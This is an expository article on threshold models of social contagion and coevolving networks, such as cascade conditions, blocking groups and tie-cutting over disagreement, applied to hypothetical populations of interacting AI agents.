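# Threshold models of social contagion and AI agents that cut ties over disagreement

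## What is a threshold model, and what kind of AI population is in question?

A threshold model is a mathematical description of a population whose members choose between two options and switch once enough others have switched. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gave the idea its standard form in sociology. Its main example is riots, but it also lists strikes, voting, migration, the spread of birth control in Korean villages, and leaving a boring lecture. In each case, what a person gains or risks by making a choice depends on how many others make it. For example, a worker who walks out alone risks more than one who joins a strike of hundreds.

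Social scientists and physicists have since used such models to explain why a choice sometimes spreads through a whole network of people and sometimes stops at the edge of a cluster, leaving two opposed groups. AI agents, programs in which a language model decides what to do next, now interact with one another too. They can disagree and stop interacting as a result. Threshold models are an obvious tool for predicting how such a population will behave, but their inventors designed them for people, and mostly for people whose ties stay fixed.

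### The parts of the model

*A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) sets out all the parts of a threshold model. The agents are the members of the population. A tie is a relation through which two agents can influence each other, and an agent's degree is its number of ties. Each agent openly takes one of two positions, 0 or 1. Each also has a threshold, the share of its contacts that must hold position 1 before it adopts that position. With a threshold of 0.4, an agent with five ties needs two contacts who hold position 1, and an agent with ten ties needs four.

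The last part is the update rule, which determines when agents look at their contacts and what they do next. In Watts's version, agents look one at a time, in random order, and an agent that has switched to 1 never goes back. A run begins with every agent at 0 except a few that the modeller sets to 1. Some of their contacts may then switch to 1, followed by some of those agents' contacts. A cascade is a chain like this, in which each adoption makes further ones more likely.

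The update rule affects the result. Oh and Porter (2018), in *Complex contagions with timers*, added a waiting time between the moment an agent's threshold is met and the moment it switches. Suppose four agents all have ties to one another, one has already adopted, and the others' thresholds are so low that one adopter is enough. If the other three each wait four steps, all have adopted by step five. If they wait two, four and six steps, the last one adopts at step seven, although the average wait is the same. On a differently shaped small network, uneven waits made the spread slightly faster on average.

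### Granovetter's crowd

In the best-known example, there is no network, and everyone can see everyone else. A hundred people are in a square. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot whatever the others do, one has a threshold of 1, one a threshold of 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That prompts the person with threshold 1 to join, those two prompt the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

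Now suppose somebody with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, which raises the average threshold from 49.5 to 49.51. The window still breaks, but nobody else in the square will join a single rioter, so the riot ends with one participant.

The arithmetic is short. Let $r(t)$ be the share of the crowd rioting at time $t$, and $F(x)$ the share of people whose threshold is $x$ or lower. Then

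$$r(t+1) = F[r(t)],$$

and the process stops where $F(r) = r$. In the original crowd $F(0)$ is 0.01, $F(0.01)$ is 0.02, and the share climbs a step at a time to 1. In the altered crowd $F(0.01)$ is still 0.01, so it sticks there at once.

Granovetter concluded that "it is hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". A newspaper would describe one crowd as a mob of radicals and the other as a lone vandal among law-abiding citizens, though the two crowds differ by only one person. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives a starker comparison. If everyone in a group has a threshold of 1, they are all eager to act, but nobody ever starts. A crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99 is far less eager on average, yet everyone in it riots.

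Small changes can also have large effects when thresholds are not evenly spaced. Granovetter tried thresholds that follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 25. As the standard deviation increases, the final number of rioters rises gradually to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of roughly 12.2. The outcome also depends on who happens to be in the crowd. If crowds of 100 form at random in a large city where every threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common, 37% of them will contain nobody with threshold 0, and another 14% will contain one such person but nobody with threshold 1. About half of the crowds will therefore produce either no rioters or one.

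Some of this fragility comes from assuming that people follow their thresholds exactly. A more general description uses a response function, which gives the probability that an agent adopts a position, given how many contacts it has and how many of them hold that position. A strict threshold is the special case in which the probability jumps from 0 to 1. Macy and Evtushenko replaced the jump with a steep S-shaped curve, so that people usually follow their thresholds but occasionally join early, hold back or drop out. When thresholds had a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2, only a quarter of simulated crowds reached nearly full participation under strict thresholds. With the small amount of randomness, practically all of them did, within about 25 steps. In groups of ten, the randomness helped much less, and outcomes stayed hard to predict. Adding randomness mostly removes the extreme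 sensitivity to one person, at least in large groups, but it is still risky to infer preferences from outcomes because cascades can get stuck at levels that do not match what people want.

### Preference and position

An agent's preference is what it favours apart from social pressure, and it can differ from the position the agent takes. Granovetter illustrates this with the sociologist David Matza's interviews with delinquent boys. Most of them did not think it right to break the law, or even much want to, but none could admit this without losing status. Their thresholds for joining in a car theft were still low. A threshold describes an agent's behaviour and does not show what the agent thinks is right.

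The models also assume that people can see each other's positions. If the first women in a village to use birth control keep quiet about it, other women whose thresholds have been passed will not know this and will not act.

### Counting contacts

A threshold can be absolute (a number of contacts who have switched) or fractional (a share of contacts). The two are equivalent in Granovetter's crowd, because the group always has 100 members, but they differ on a network where people have different numbers of contacts. The choice between them depends on how contacts who have not switched affect a person. Centola and Macy (2007) point out in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* that these contacts have no effect under an absolute threshold, just as having many healthy friends doesn't make a person less likely to catch a cold from a sick one. Under a fractional threshold they discourage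 switching, as when someone's willingness to stop littering depends on how many neighbours still litter. The fractional version seems the better default for two positions that exclude each other, since contacts who hold the old position are hardly neutral.

The same fractional threshold can require different numbers of adopters. At a threshold of 1/8, an agent with eight contacts needs one adopter, and an agent with 48 contacts needs six. Centola and Macy call a contagion simple if one source is enough to spread it, and complex if it needs two or more. The sources must be different people, so hearing the same thing repeatedly from one friend counts only once. Centola and Macy give several reasons why one source may not be enough: the behaviour may be beneficial only when others share it, it may lack credibility or legitimacy until several people vouch for it, or it may depend on shared excitement.

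*Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off* (Wan, Riedl and Lazer, 2024) uses a looser definition. Each exposure has some chance of causing adoption, and a contagion is complex if that chance changes once enough different contacts have adopted. Suppose the chance is 0.2 per exposure at first and 0.8 from the second contact onwards. Three exposures to the same contact each keep the 0.2 chance, so the probability of adoption is $1 - 0.8^3$, or about 49%. One exposure to each of three different contacts raises it to $1 - 0.8 \times 0.2 \times 0.2$, or about 97%.

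Controversial positions tend to spread as complex contagions. Guilbeault, Becker and Centola (2017), in *Complex Contagions*, review studies of Twitter in which political hashtags spread through reinforcement from several users, while hashtags built on idioms or memes needed only one. One of those studies attributed the difference to risk, because using a political hashtag means publicly taking a side that might alienate one's own circle. The theory thus already includes the fear of losing contacts as a reason people hold back, even where the model never lets a tie break.

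### One-way and reversible adoption

Watts's agents never return to their old position, and neither do those in *Aging in binary-state models* (Abella, San Miguel and Ramasco, 2022), which describes the change as adopting a technology. One-way adoption is a fair simplification for a riot that lasts an evening, but a poor one for a lasting dispute between two positions, where an agent can be persuaded to switch and later to switch back. If agents can move in both directions, adoption is reversible and the model needs a response function for each direction, with no reason to assume that the two mirror each other. In a study of Skype that Guilbeault and colleagues summarise, people were more likely to join as the share of their contacts who had joined rose, but they quit without any visible cascade.

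Granovetter assigned a threshold of 100% to people who would never join. Later work uses the term "committed agents" for agents that never change position.

### Conforming and sorting

An agent that disagrees with its contacts can end the disagreement by changing its position (conforming) or changing its partners (sorting). Riot models describe conforming, but Granovetter took the idea of a threshold from the economist Thomas Schelling's models of residential segregation, which describe sorting. In those models, a household leaves the neighbourhood once enough households of its own colour have left. As in the crowd example, the outcome can be a poor guide to individual preferences, because people who would each tolerate a fair number of neighbours from another group can still end up in areas with almost none.

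*Sociophysics models inspired by the Ising model* (Mullick and Sen, 2025) describes sociophysics as the use of statistical physics to analyse social phenomena. Statistical physics explains the behaviour of large systems by the interactions of their many small parts. Its standard model of a magnet, the Ising model, consists of "spins" that point up or down and tend to line up with their neighbours. If up and down stand for yes and no, the model becomes a crude picture of people who grow more alike by talking.

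Researchers treat coevolving networks, in which positions and ties change together and affect each other, as a separate topic. The review *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) covers them in their own part and excludes social contagion as a distinct domain. Agents that have thresholds and also cut ties therefore fall somewhat between two literatures.

### The AI population

The population consists of AI agents that each take one of two incompatible positions, see their contacts' positions, and can lose ties over disagreement. An agent's position is what it openly writes or does, while its preference is what it would choose with no peers in view. Model bias is a language model's lean towards one option, whether it exists before the model has any peer's answer or appears only as agents interact.

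Suppose many companies run AI purchasing assistants that choose which other assistants to trade with. Two contract formats are in use, and a deal requires both sides to use the same one. An assistant whose partner insists on the other format can switch formats or look for another partner. Another example is an online forum where only AI agents post, follow and unfollow one another, and a proposed rule divides them. In other cases, people may decide which ties to cut. A firm might block every outside agent that rejects a certain security policy, and its own agent would then lose those contacts whatever position it would have taken later.

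All of these are forms of severance, which means ending a tie because the two agents hold incompatible positions. If one of them then forms a tie with another agent, as when the assistant finds a new trading partner, the severance and the new tie together are called rewiring. Enough severance or rewiring can produce camps, which are groups that share a position and have most or all of their ties inside the group. If no ties remain between some parts of the network, this is called fragmentation.

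### What a prediction needs

Predicting where such a population ends up requires knowing how its agents respond to peers, which agents have ties to each other, and when those ties end.

The response function describes how agents react, but the outcome also depends on who is connected to whom, as Granovetter showed by adding friendships to the crowd. A person with a threshold of 50% would not join if 48 of 100 people were rioting. But if the person has 20 friends present, 15 of them rioting, and friends count double, the perceived share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins. When simulations added such friendships to a crowd in which all 100 people would otherwise have rioted, the most common outcome was a single rioter for most of the combinations tried. Individual thresholds also can't be inferred from the population's behavior alone. *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter’s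 threshold model for social tipping* shows that agents who all require the same share of their contacts can behave, as a population, as if their thresholds differed widely, because their places in the network differ.

Classic threshold models specify only how agents respond to their neighbors and which agents are tied. In Watts's model, the network is set before any agent switches and stays the same. A model in which agents cut ties over disagreement must also specify what triggers a break, how long a disagreement can last before the break, who decides, and whether a new tie replaces the old one.

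The order in which contacts cut ties and change positions can determine whether an agent switches. For example, an agent holds position A and has ten ties, six of them to agents that hold B. Its threshold for adopting B is 0.7, so it will switch if one more contact does. But if three of the B-holders cut their ties to it first, it has seven contacts, three of which hold B. When the same contact then switches to B, the share is only four in seven, or 57%, and the agent stays with A, even though its threshold and preference are the same as before. If the contact had switched before the ties were cut, the agent would have adopted B and disagreed with its three remaining A-holding contacts instead.

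## When does one position sweep a fixed network, and when do two camps survive?

If no tie ever breaks, how far a new position spreads depends on how agents respond to their contacts and how those contacts cluster. One calculation shows when a single adopter can set off a cascade in a random network. Another identifies the groups in any network that a cascade cannot enter. Both assume strict thresholds, and some of their best-known results change when agents sometimes adopt before reaching their thresholds or can change back.

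### When one adopter is enough

Everyone in Granovetter's crowd sees the first rioter, but in a large network where each agent has few ties, only the first adopter's contacts see it, and each of them usually sees just one adopter. If an agent has $k$ contacts, one adopter is $1/k$ of them, which is enough to switch the agent only if its threshold is $1/k$ or lower. Watts calls such agents vulnerable. At a threshold of 0.18, an agent with five ties is vulnerable, since 1/5 is 0.20, but an agent with six is not, since 1/6 is about 0.17.

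A cascade from a single adopter therefore needs vulnerable agents with ties to other vulnerable agents, and so on across the network. Watts worked out when this happens in a random network, where two contacts of the same agent rarely have a tie to each other. Let $p_k$ be the share of agents with degree $k$, $z$ the average degree, and $\rho_k$ the probability that an agent of degree $k$ is vulnerable. Now follow a tie outwards from an adopter. Well-connected agents sit at the end of more ties, so the agent at the far end has degree $k$ with probability $kp_k/z$. It switches with probability $\rho_k$, and it then has $k-1$ other ties through which to influence others. On average, each tie leads to this many new ones:

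$$\frac{1}{z}\sum_k k(k-1)\,\rho_k\,p_k$$

If the number is above 1, the chain can grow to cover a sizeable share of even an infinite network, but if it is below 1, the chain dies out. Watts calls the requirement that the number exceed 1 the cascade condition.

Adding ties raises $k(k-1)$ but lowers $\rho_k$, so both very sparse and very dense networks resist cascades. If every agent has a threshold of 0.18 and ties are random, the condition holds for average degrees from just over 1 to about 5.8. Below that range, nearly everyone is vulnerable, but the network is split into small separate pieces, so a cascade soon runs out of agents to reach. Above it, the network is well connected, but one adopter is too small a share of most agents' contacts to move them.

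Near the sparse limit, cascades come in all sizes, and the best-connected agents are much more likely than others to start a large one. Near the dense limit, almost every cascade stops immediately, but a very rare one spreads to the whole network. In Watts's simulations of 1,000 agents with an average degree of 6.14 (the dense limit is slightly higher in a finite network than in an infinite one), one trial in 1,000 produced a global cascade, and it covered the whole population. The network would have looked stable in the other 999 trials. Large cascades spread so far because agents that would ignore one adopting neighbor begin to have several.

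Varied thresholds make cascades possible over a wider range of average degrees, while very uneven degrees narrow that range. An agent with a low threshold can have many ties through which to pass the position on, but an agent that is vulnerable only because it has few ties can pass it to only a few others.

The condition applies to a tiny initial group and a network without clustering. *Complex Contagions and hybrid phase transitions in unclustered and clustered random networks* (Miller, 2018) confirms it for that case and finds that it does not hold in general once the network contains triangles. The paper also shows that a larger initial group can succeed where a small one fails. In one set of simulations, 400,000 agents had two, four or six ties each and adopted once half of their contacts had. As the initial share of adopters rose from 7.5% to 17.5%, the final share jumped, with no intermediate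 outcomes. Just above the critical initial share, the spread nearly stalled, leaving many agents close to their thresholds, and then a second wave spread through the population.

### The group that stops a cascade

Watts's condition describes random networks on average. *Contagion* (Morris, 2000) gives an exact test for any particular network, using a model in which players each choose one of two actions to match their neighbours. A group's cohesion is the smallest share of their ties that any of its members has inside the group. If all agents have threshold $q$, a cascade that starts outside a group cannot enter it when the group's cohesion is greater than $1-q$. Any cascade that stops before reaching everyone has been blocked by such a group.

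No member of the group can be the first in it to adopt, because all its adopting contacts would then be outside the group. More than a fraction $1-q$ of its ties are inside the group, so the share of adopters among its contacts would be less than $q$, which is below its threshold. So nobody in the group adopts.

The converse also holds. With one-way adoption, a cascade always stops after at most as many steps as there are agents. Once it has stopped, the share of adopters among each remaining holdout's contacts is below $q$, or that holdout would have switched. More than $1-q$ of its contacts are therefore holdouts too, so the holdouts together form a group with the cohesion that the test requires.

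Suppose there are two groups of five agents. Within each group, every agent has a tie to every other, and a single tie joins the two groups. Everyone in the first group has adopted, and nobody in the second has. The agent in the second group with a tie to the first has five contacts, one of which has adopted, so its share of adopting contacts is 0.2. The other four agents in the second group have no adopting contacts.

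At a threshold of 0.3, the second group does not adopt, because every member has more than the required 70% of its ties inside the group. The bridge agent has the smallest share, at 80%. At a threshold of 0.2, the bridge agent adopts. Each of the others then has one adopter among its four contacts, or 0.25, which is above the threshold, so they all adopt too. A small difference in threshold therefore determines whether the same network keeps two camps or ends up with one.

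More ties between the groups do not necessarily help, because their arrangement matters too. At the threshold of 0.3, every agent in the second group needs two adopting contacts:

| Ties from the first group | What happens in the second group |
|---|---|
| One tie | Nobody adopts |
| Two ties to the same agent | That agent adopts (2 of 6), but the other four hold out (1 of 4 each) |
| Three ties to three different agents | Nobody adopts (each of the three sees 1 of 5) |
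| Two ties to one agent and one to another | The agent with two adopts (2 of 6), then the agent with one (2 of 5), then the rest (2 of 4) |

When two ties lead to the same agent, the group of five no longer blocks the cascade, but the four agents behind the bridge do. Each of those four has three of its four ties, or 75%, inside the smaller group. Finding blocking groups therefore requires looking inside communities as well as at their borders.

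Morris also proved that if the threshold is above one half, no finite group of adopters can win over an entire infinite population in which each agent has a limited number of contacts, however those contacts are arranged. The proof counts the ties between adopters and non-adopters. When an agent adopts, more than half of its contacts have already adopted. Its adoption removes its ties to them from the count and adds its ties to non-adopters, which are fewer, so the count falls. Because the count starts finite and cannot go below zero, adoption must eventually stop. The same argument applies to finite networks. If 20 initial adopters have 100 ties to the rest of the population, they can win over at most 100 others, even in a population of a million.

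Many networks have limits much lower than one half. On a square grid where each agent has four contacts, the highest threshold at which a finite group can win over everyone is 1/4. In Morris's example of regions, which resembles the two groups of five, each agent has ties to everyone in its own region and to one agent in each of the two neighbouring regions. With five agents per region, the limit is 1/6. A position spreads less easily into larger regions because each outside contact is a smaller share of an agent's contacts.

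### Wide bridges

The last row of the table is a small case of what Centola and Macy call a wide bridge. They measure a bridge between two neighbourhoods by its width, meaning the number of ties in it, as well as by the distance it spans. Suppose an agent needs $a$ adopting contacts. The first agent on the far side needs $a$ ties from the adopters. The next needs only $a-1$, because the first has now joined them, and so on. The smallest width that can carry the position across is

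$$a+(a-1)+\dots+1=\frac{a(a+1)}{2}.$$

The bridge must have at least one tie if agents need one adopter, three if they need two, and 15 if they need five.

Their main example is a ring on which every agent has ties to the two nearest agents on each side. If each agent adopts only once two of its four neighbors have, no agent is vulnerable in Watts's sense. Yet two adjacent adopters are enough to convert the whole ring, because the next agent always has ties to both of the last two adopters. Watts's condition fails here because the network is clustered.

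Replacing some of these local ties with random ones gives a simple contagion shortcuts to distant parts of the ring. But when agents need two adopters, a single long tie converts nobody, and the local tie it replaced may have been essential. Each local bridge on this ring has exactly three ties and needs all of them. Three random ties almost never form a usable new bridge, even with only 16 agents, while removing three local ties almost always breaks the ring.

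Centola and Macy found the same tension on a grid of 40,000 agents with eight contacts each. When agents needed two adopting contacts before they would adopt, replacing a moderate share of ties with random ones sped up cascades, because the grid had more ties than the cascades needed. But once about 10% of ties were random, cascades went from almost always succeeding to almost always failing. When agents needed three adopting contacts, this happened at about 3%. Every run reached either at least 99% of the agents or fewer than 1%. In a clustered network with a few very well-connected agents, rewiring about one tie in a thousand was enough to prevent nearly all cascades that required two adopting contacts.

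If thresholds are strict, two communities with many scattered ties between them can hold different positions indefinitely, even though a few well-placed ties would bring them to the same one. The number of ties between two communities is therefore not enough to predict whether one will convert the other.

### When agents sometimes adopt early

Holdouts are most likely to survive when thresholds are strict, meaning that agents never adopt below them. In the earlier example, two groups of five are joined by one tie and the threshold is 0.3. If an agent with one adopting contact instead has a 5% chance of adopting at each step, the bridge agent adopts after 20 steps on average. The other four then have one adopting contact each, and one of them adopts after about five more steps. The rest now have at least two adopters among their four contacts, so they adopt too. The whole group adopts in fewer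 than 30 steps on average, whereas with a strict threshold it would have held out forever.

Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018), in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, proved that such noise can reverse the conclusion about random ties. They compared the same ring of $n$ agents, each needing two adopters, with a rewired version in which agents keep the ties to their immediate neighbours but random ties replace the others. Under strict thresholds, the position covers the original ring in about $n/2$ steps and never covers the rewired one. If agents with a single adopting contact have a probability $q$ of adopting at each step (here $q$ is the noise level, not the threshold), the original ring still needs at least about $n/4$ steps. The time for the rewired ring grows roughly as $\sqrt{n}/q$, apart from a factor that increases very slowly.

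Early adoptions carry the position from neighbour to neighbour along the rewired ring. Once the stretch of adopters is somewhat longer than $\sqrt{n}$, two of its random ties probably lead to the same distant agent. That agent sees two adopters and starts a new stretch, and the process repeats. In large populations, the random ties speed up the spread if $q$ is well above $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is one in a thousand for a million agents. If agents need to see three adopters, $q$ must be well above $n^{-1/3}$, which is one in a hundred for the same population.

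The result also holds outside rings. Eckles and colleagues simulated contagions on hundreds of real social networks, including Facebook friendships at American colleges and villages in China, India and Uganda. Agents had a 5% chance of adopting after one contact had adopted, and always adopted after two had. In every dataset, rewiring a tenth of the ties at random shortened the average time to reach 90% of the population. In the Chinese villages, adding 10% more ties at random sped up the spread more than adding 25% more between people who already had a contact in common.

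Centola and Macy had tested probabilistic thresholds and still found that random ties slowed the spread. Their result differs because their agents reconsidered at every step and could easily drop the new position. The proof by Eckles and colleagues requires adoption to last, with the probability of reverting at each step far below $1/\sqrt{n}$. A bridge agent that switches early and then reconsiders will probably go back, because four of its five contacts still hold the old position. Long ties are therefore more likely to help spread a purchase or an installed system than a position that agents can freely drop.

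Wan and colleagues mapped the region between these results by varying both the chance of adoption per exposure before reinforcement, $p_1$, and the chance after it, $p_2$. They ran each combination on clustered rings and on random networks with the same degree. Random networks can sustain a cascade without any reinforcement if $p_1$ is above

$$p_1^*=1-\left(1-\frac{1}{k-1}\right)^{1/T},$$

where $k$ is the degree and $T$ is the number of steps for which an adopter stays influential. With ten contacts and one step of influence, this is about 11%. With five steps, it falls to about 2%. Clustered networks have the advantage mainly when $p_1$ is too low for random ties to work and $p_2$ is high enough for reinforcement to carry the position.

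That combination is fairly narrow. Wan and colleagues counted clustering as better when it brought the position to at least 5% more of the population. In the most favourable setting they examined, with ten contacts, adopters influential for one step and reinforcement from the second adopter onwards, this happened in 22% of the combinations in which $p_2$ was at least as high as $p_1$. It required $p_2$ to be at least about 1.9 times $p_1$, and they note that studies of human peer influence rarely find a ratio above two. More contacts, longer influence or a later start to reinforcement generally reduced that share further. If adopters stayed influential for the whole run, clustering helped only when $p_1$ was almost zero. In much of the remaining space, both networks reached everyone, but the random one was faster.

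The 22% is a share of possible parameter values, not an estimate of how many real behaviours benefit from clustering. It does show how much Centola and Macy's result depends on a strict threshold, since clustering helps most where $p_1$ is near 0 and $p_2$ is near 1. People rarely respond this sharply. AI agents might respond more or less sharply than people do, and finding out requires measuring their responses.

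Partial conviction, like chance, can carry a cascade past a threshold. Belaustegui, Sinhmar and colleagues (2026) model this in *A Continuous-Time and State-Space Relaxation of the Linear Threshold Model*, where an agent's opinion can take any value from 0 to 1, so a partly convinced agent already has some influence on others. They prove that, for suitable parameters, every agent that adopts under strict thresholds also adopts in this version. If social influence is weak enough, the two versions produce the same cascades. Otherwise a cascade can spread further in the relaxed version, and can even start from outside signals that are each too weak to convince any agent on their own.

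### Holdouts are not a rival party

In a model with one-way adoption, only the adopters can gain members. When a cascade stops partway, the network looks split into two camps, but the holdouts can at best avoid losing more members.

Adopters also need no support to keep their position. Suppose a fully connected group of five has one adopter and a threshold of 0.3. For each of the other four, one contact in four is an adopter, a share of 0.25, so none of them adopts. The adopter keeps its position forever, even though all four of its contacts hold the other one. If it could reconsider, it would switch back.

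Morris's players can switch in either direction, so both groups must be cohesive for both positions to last. A player takes position 1 if at least a share $q$ of its contacts hold it, and otherwise takes position 0. The group that holds 1 therefore needs a cohesion of at least $q$, and everyone else must form a group with a cohesion of at least $1-q$. The two groups of five meet both requirements at $q=0.3$, since each has a cohesion of 0.8. Position 1 is easier to sustain at this threshold, because its group needs only 30% of each member's ties to be inside it, while the other group needs 70%.

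Morris proved that such arrangements exist in any infinite network where the number of agents within $n$ steps of a starting point grows more slowly than exponentially, provided that $q$ lies between the network's contagion limit and one minus that limit. This range always includes $q=1/2$, where neither position is easier to adopt. The result does not guarantee that a population will reach such an arrangement. For example, if agents on a line alternate between the two positions and all reconsider at the same moment, each agent sees two contacts on the other side and switches, so they keep swapping forever.

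Occasional mistakes weaken this kind of coexistence too. Morris summarises earlier work on finite populations in which players sometimes choose the less suitable action at random. If mistakes are rare, most players hold the position with the lower threshold most of the time in the long run, whatever the starting arrangement. Reaching that state can take a very long time when everyone interacts with everyone, but it happens quickly when every player belongs to a small, close-knit group. A few mistakes inside such a group are enough to convert it, even though it can resist pressure from outside.

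### When both positions recruit

Vasconcelos, Levin and Pinheiro (2019), in *Consensus and Polarisation in Competing Complex Contagion Processes*, gave each of two positions its own response function. An agent that holds A switches to B with a probability equal to the share of its contacts that hold B, raised to a power $\alpha_{AB}$. Switches from B to A follow the same rule with a separate power, $\alpha_{BA}$. A power above 1 makes agents hard to persuade until most of their contacts hold the other position, much like a high threshold. A power below 1 makes even a small minority persuasive. If one power is infinite, nobody switches in that direction and the model becomes a one-way cascade again.

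Suppose first that everyone interacts with everyone and that $x$ is the share holding A. The share of A grows as B-holders convert and shrinks as A-holders do:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=(1-x)\,x^{\alpha_{BA}}-x\,(1-x)^{\alpha_{AB}}.$$

Suppose 60% of the population holds A. If both powers are 2, A gains $0.4\times0.6^2=0.144$ and loses $0.6\times0.4^2=0.096$, so the majority grows until everyone holds A. If both powers are 0.5, A gains about 0.31 and loses about 0.38, so the majority shrinks until the population is evenly split. If both powers are exactly 1, the gains and losses cancel, and the split in a finite population changes only by chance.

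When both powers are above 1 but unequal, the position that is harder to adopt must start with a majority to win. With $\alpha_{BA}=3$ and $\alpha_{AB}=2$, the tipping point is where $x^2=1-x$, so A wins only if it starts with more than about 62% of the agents. If one power is above 1 and the other below, the position that is easier to adopt wins from any mixed start.

The even split that follows from low powers is temporary in a finite population, because chance will eventually produce unanimity. But Vasconcelos and colleagues calculated that this would take around $10^{13}$ generations even with only 100 agents. The two positions coexist without forming camps, since agents keep switching in both directions and their holders remain mixed together.

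Camps appear when both powers are above 1 and the network has separate communities. In simulations, Vasconcelos and colleagues joined two networks through random ties involving only 4% of the agents. Each community could reach its own consensus, sometimes on different positions, and neither could then convert the other. Without such communities, the same responses led to a single position, though more slowly than when all agents interacted with each other. Sparse networks also made lasting mixtures less common. When the powers were below 1 but unequal, the easier position often took over completely where the equation predicts both would survive.

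When agents are evenly divided, the pattern of ties between them can distinguish a mixture from two camps, which a survey of their positions could not. In a mixture, an agent's close contacts are somewhat more likely than average to share its position, and the resemblance fades with distance. With two camps, agreement stays high across each community and drops abruptly at its border. The remedies also differ. Vasconcelos and colleagues expect changes to the network to have little effect on a mixture, because it comes from how easily agents change their minds. Two camps, however, depend on having few ties between them. Only the agents along the border switch positions, and they are also the ones who could lose ties if disagreement can end a relation.

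## What happens when disagreement cuts ties?

Cutting a tie can keep an agent from switching opinions if the cut happens before the agent reconsiders. Suppose an agent holds opinion B and switches to A once at least 60% of its contacts hold A. Three of its five contacts hold A, so it switches if it reconsiders now. If it first cuts its tie to one of those three, only two of its four remaining contacts hold A, and it stays with B.

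The result therefore depends on how fast ties break compared with how often agents reconsider. If each of the three opposing ties has a 30% chance of breaking before the agent next reconsiders, all three survive with probability $0.7^3$, or 34%, so the agent keeps its position about two times in three. Each cut also raises the share of the agent's ties that are within its own camp, so cutting ties can create the kind of cohesive group that blocks a cascade on a fixed network.

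### When every disagreement ends a tie at once

At one extreme, ties break before any agent can reconsider. Suppose a coin toss gives each agent in a random network either position A or position B, and every tie between agents with different positions then disappears without being replaced. Each agent's remaining contacts all agree with it, so no agent with a threshold above zero has a reason to switch, and the size of the threshold doesn't affect the outcome. Each final camp is a group of agents who share a position and are still connected, directly or through others in the group.

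Their sizes follow from the average number of ties, $c$. Half of an agent's ties lead to its own side, so each side is a random network with an average degree of $c/2$. As Durrett, Gleeson and colleagues (2012) note in *Graph fission in an evolving voter model*, a random network with an average degree above 1 has a "giant component", a connected part that contains a sizeable share of all agents. Let $S$ be the share of one side's members in that part. A member is outside it only if none of its ties lead there. It has $cS/2$ such ties on average, and in a random network the chance of having none is $e^{-cS/2}$. Therefore

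$$S = 1-e^{-cS/2}.$$

| Average ties before severance | Agents in the largest connected part before | Members of each side in its largest camp after | Agents left with no ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 99.7% | 94% | 5% |
| 3 | 94% | 58% | 22% |
| 1.8 | 73% | No large camp | 41% |

When agents have 1.8 ties on average, most of the population starts out connected, but cutting ties across an even split leaves agents with an average of 0.9, and both sides break into small fragments. An uneven split fragments the smaller side most. If agents have six ties on average and only 20% of them hold B, B-holders keep an average of 1.2 ties each, and 31% of them end up in one connected group, compared with 99% of agents on the other side. In this population, a minority smaller than one sixth could not form a large connected group.

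Camps lose the most ties when agents' positions are assigned by coin toss. When a position spreads from contact to contact instead, its holders have more ties to one another than they would by chance, so fewer of their ties are cut over disagreement.

Gil and Zanette (2006), in *Coevolution of agents and networks*, also made broken ties permanent, but let agents persuade each other. In their model, everyone starts with a random position and a tie to everyone else. At each step, two connected agents meet. If they disagree, one may adopt the other's position, and if neither does, their tie may break. The final state depends on a single number, $q$, the share of changes that are changes of position rather than broken ties.

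At $q=0$ only ties change, and the population splits into two fully connected camps with about half of the original ties. At $q=1$ everyone ends up agreeing and every tie survives. Between these extremes, the network can lose far more than half of its ties. With 100 agents, the surviving share fell to about 13% at its lowest point. An agent that changes sides now disagrees with its former allies, and many of its ties to them then break too. *Contact processes and moment closure on adaptive networks* (2010) attributes the minimum to values of $q$ at which most disagreeing ties break between one change of position and the next, but too few break to isolate the camps.

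A little persuasion was enough to make the split uneven. With 500 agents and $q=0.005$, nearly everyone ended in one of two main camps, and the larger never held more than about 70% of the population. At $q=0.3$, some runs ended in a single community, while others ended with two main camps of very uneven size and typically about a tenth of the agents in small groups outside both. Larger populations need less persuasion to split unevenly, because a break removes one tie while a change of position can affect an agent's ties to everyone else. This effect of population size arises because every agent starts out tied to every other, which is realistic for a small group but not for a large one.

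### A race between copying and rewiring

Most models replace each broken tie, so the number of ties stays the same. In Holme and Newman's model (*Nonequilibrium phase transition in the coevolution of networks and opinions*, 2006), each step begins with a random agent. With probability $\phi$, the agent moves one of its ties to a random agent that shares its position. Otherwise it copies the position of a random contact. Physicists call the copying rule on its own the voter model. It has no threshold. For example, an agent with three A-holders among its five contacts copies A 60% of the time. The voter model is the case in which both powers in Vasconcelos and colleagues' model equal 1.

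Holme and Newman started with many positions instead of two, each held by about ten agents. If agents only rewire, those small groups become separate communities, and if they only copy, one position takes over the main connected part of the network. With an average of four ties per agent, a giant community of agreeing agents formed when $\phi$ was below about 0.46, and all communities stayed small when it was above that value.

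Vazquez, Eguíluz and San Miguel (2007), in *Generic absorbing transition in coevolution dynamics*, reduced the model to two positions, each held by about half of the agents at the start. Every agent begins with the same number of ties, $m$. At each step, a random agent looks at one random contact:

1. If they agree, nothing happens.
2. If they disagree, then with probability $p$ the agent drops the contact and forms a tie to a random agent that shares its position.
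3. Otherwise, with probability $1-p$, the agent copies the contact.

So $p$ measures how often agents sort rather than conform when they act on a disagreement, not the absolute rate at which ties break.

The critical value of $p$ comes from counting the ties that join opposing positions. Rewiring removes exactly one of them. Copying removes one too, but the agent now disagrees with every contact on its old side. If opposing ties are rare, all of its other $m-1$ contacts were on that side, so copying removes one opposing tie and creates $m-1$, a net gain of $m-2$. The average change per disagreement is therefore

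$$(1-p)(m-2)-p.$$

If this is positive, a few opposing ties multiply and the two sides stay entangled. If it is negative, opposing ties die out and the network freezes into two separate camps. The change comes where the expression equals zero:

$$p_c=\frac{m-2}{m-1}.$$

Agents with four ties each would have to settle an estimated 2/3 of their disagreements by changing partners before the network broke up. With ten ties each, the estimate rises to 8/9.

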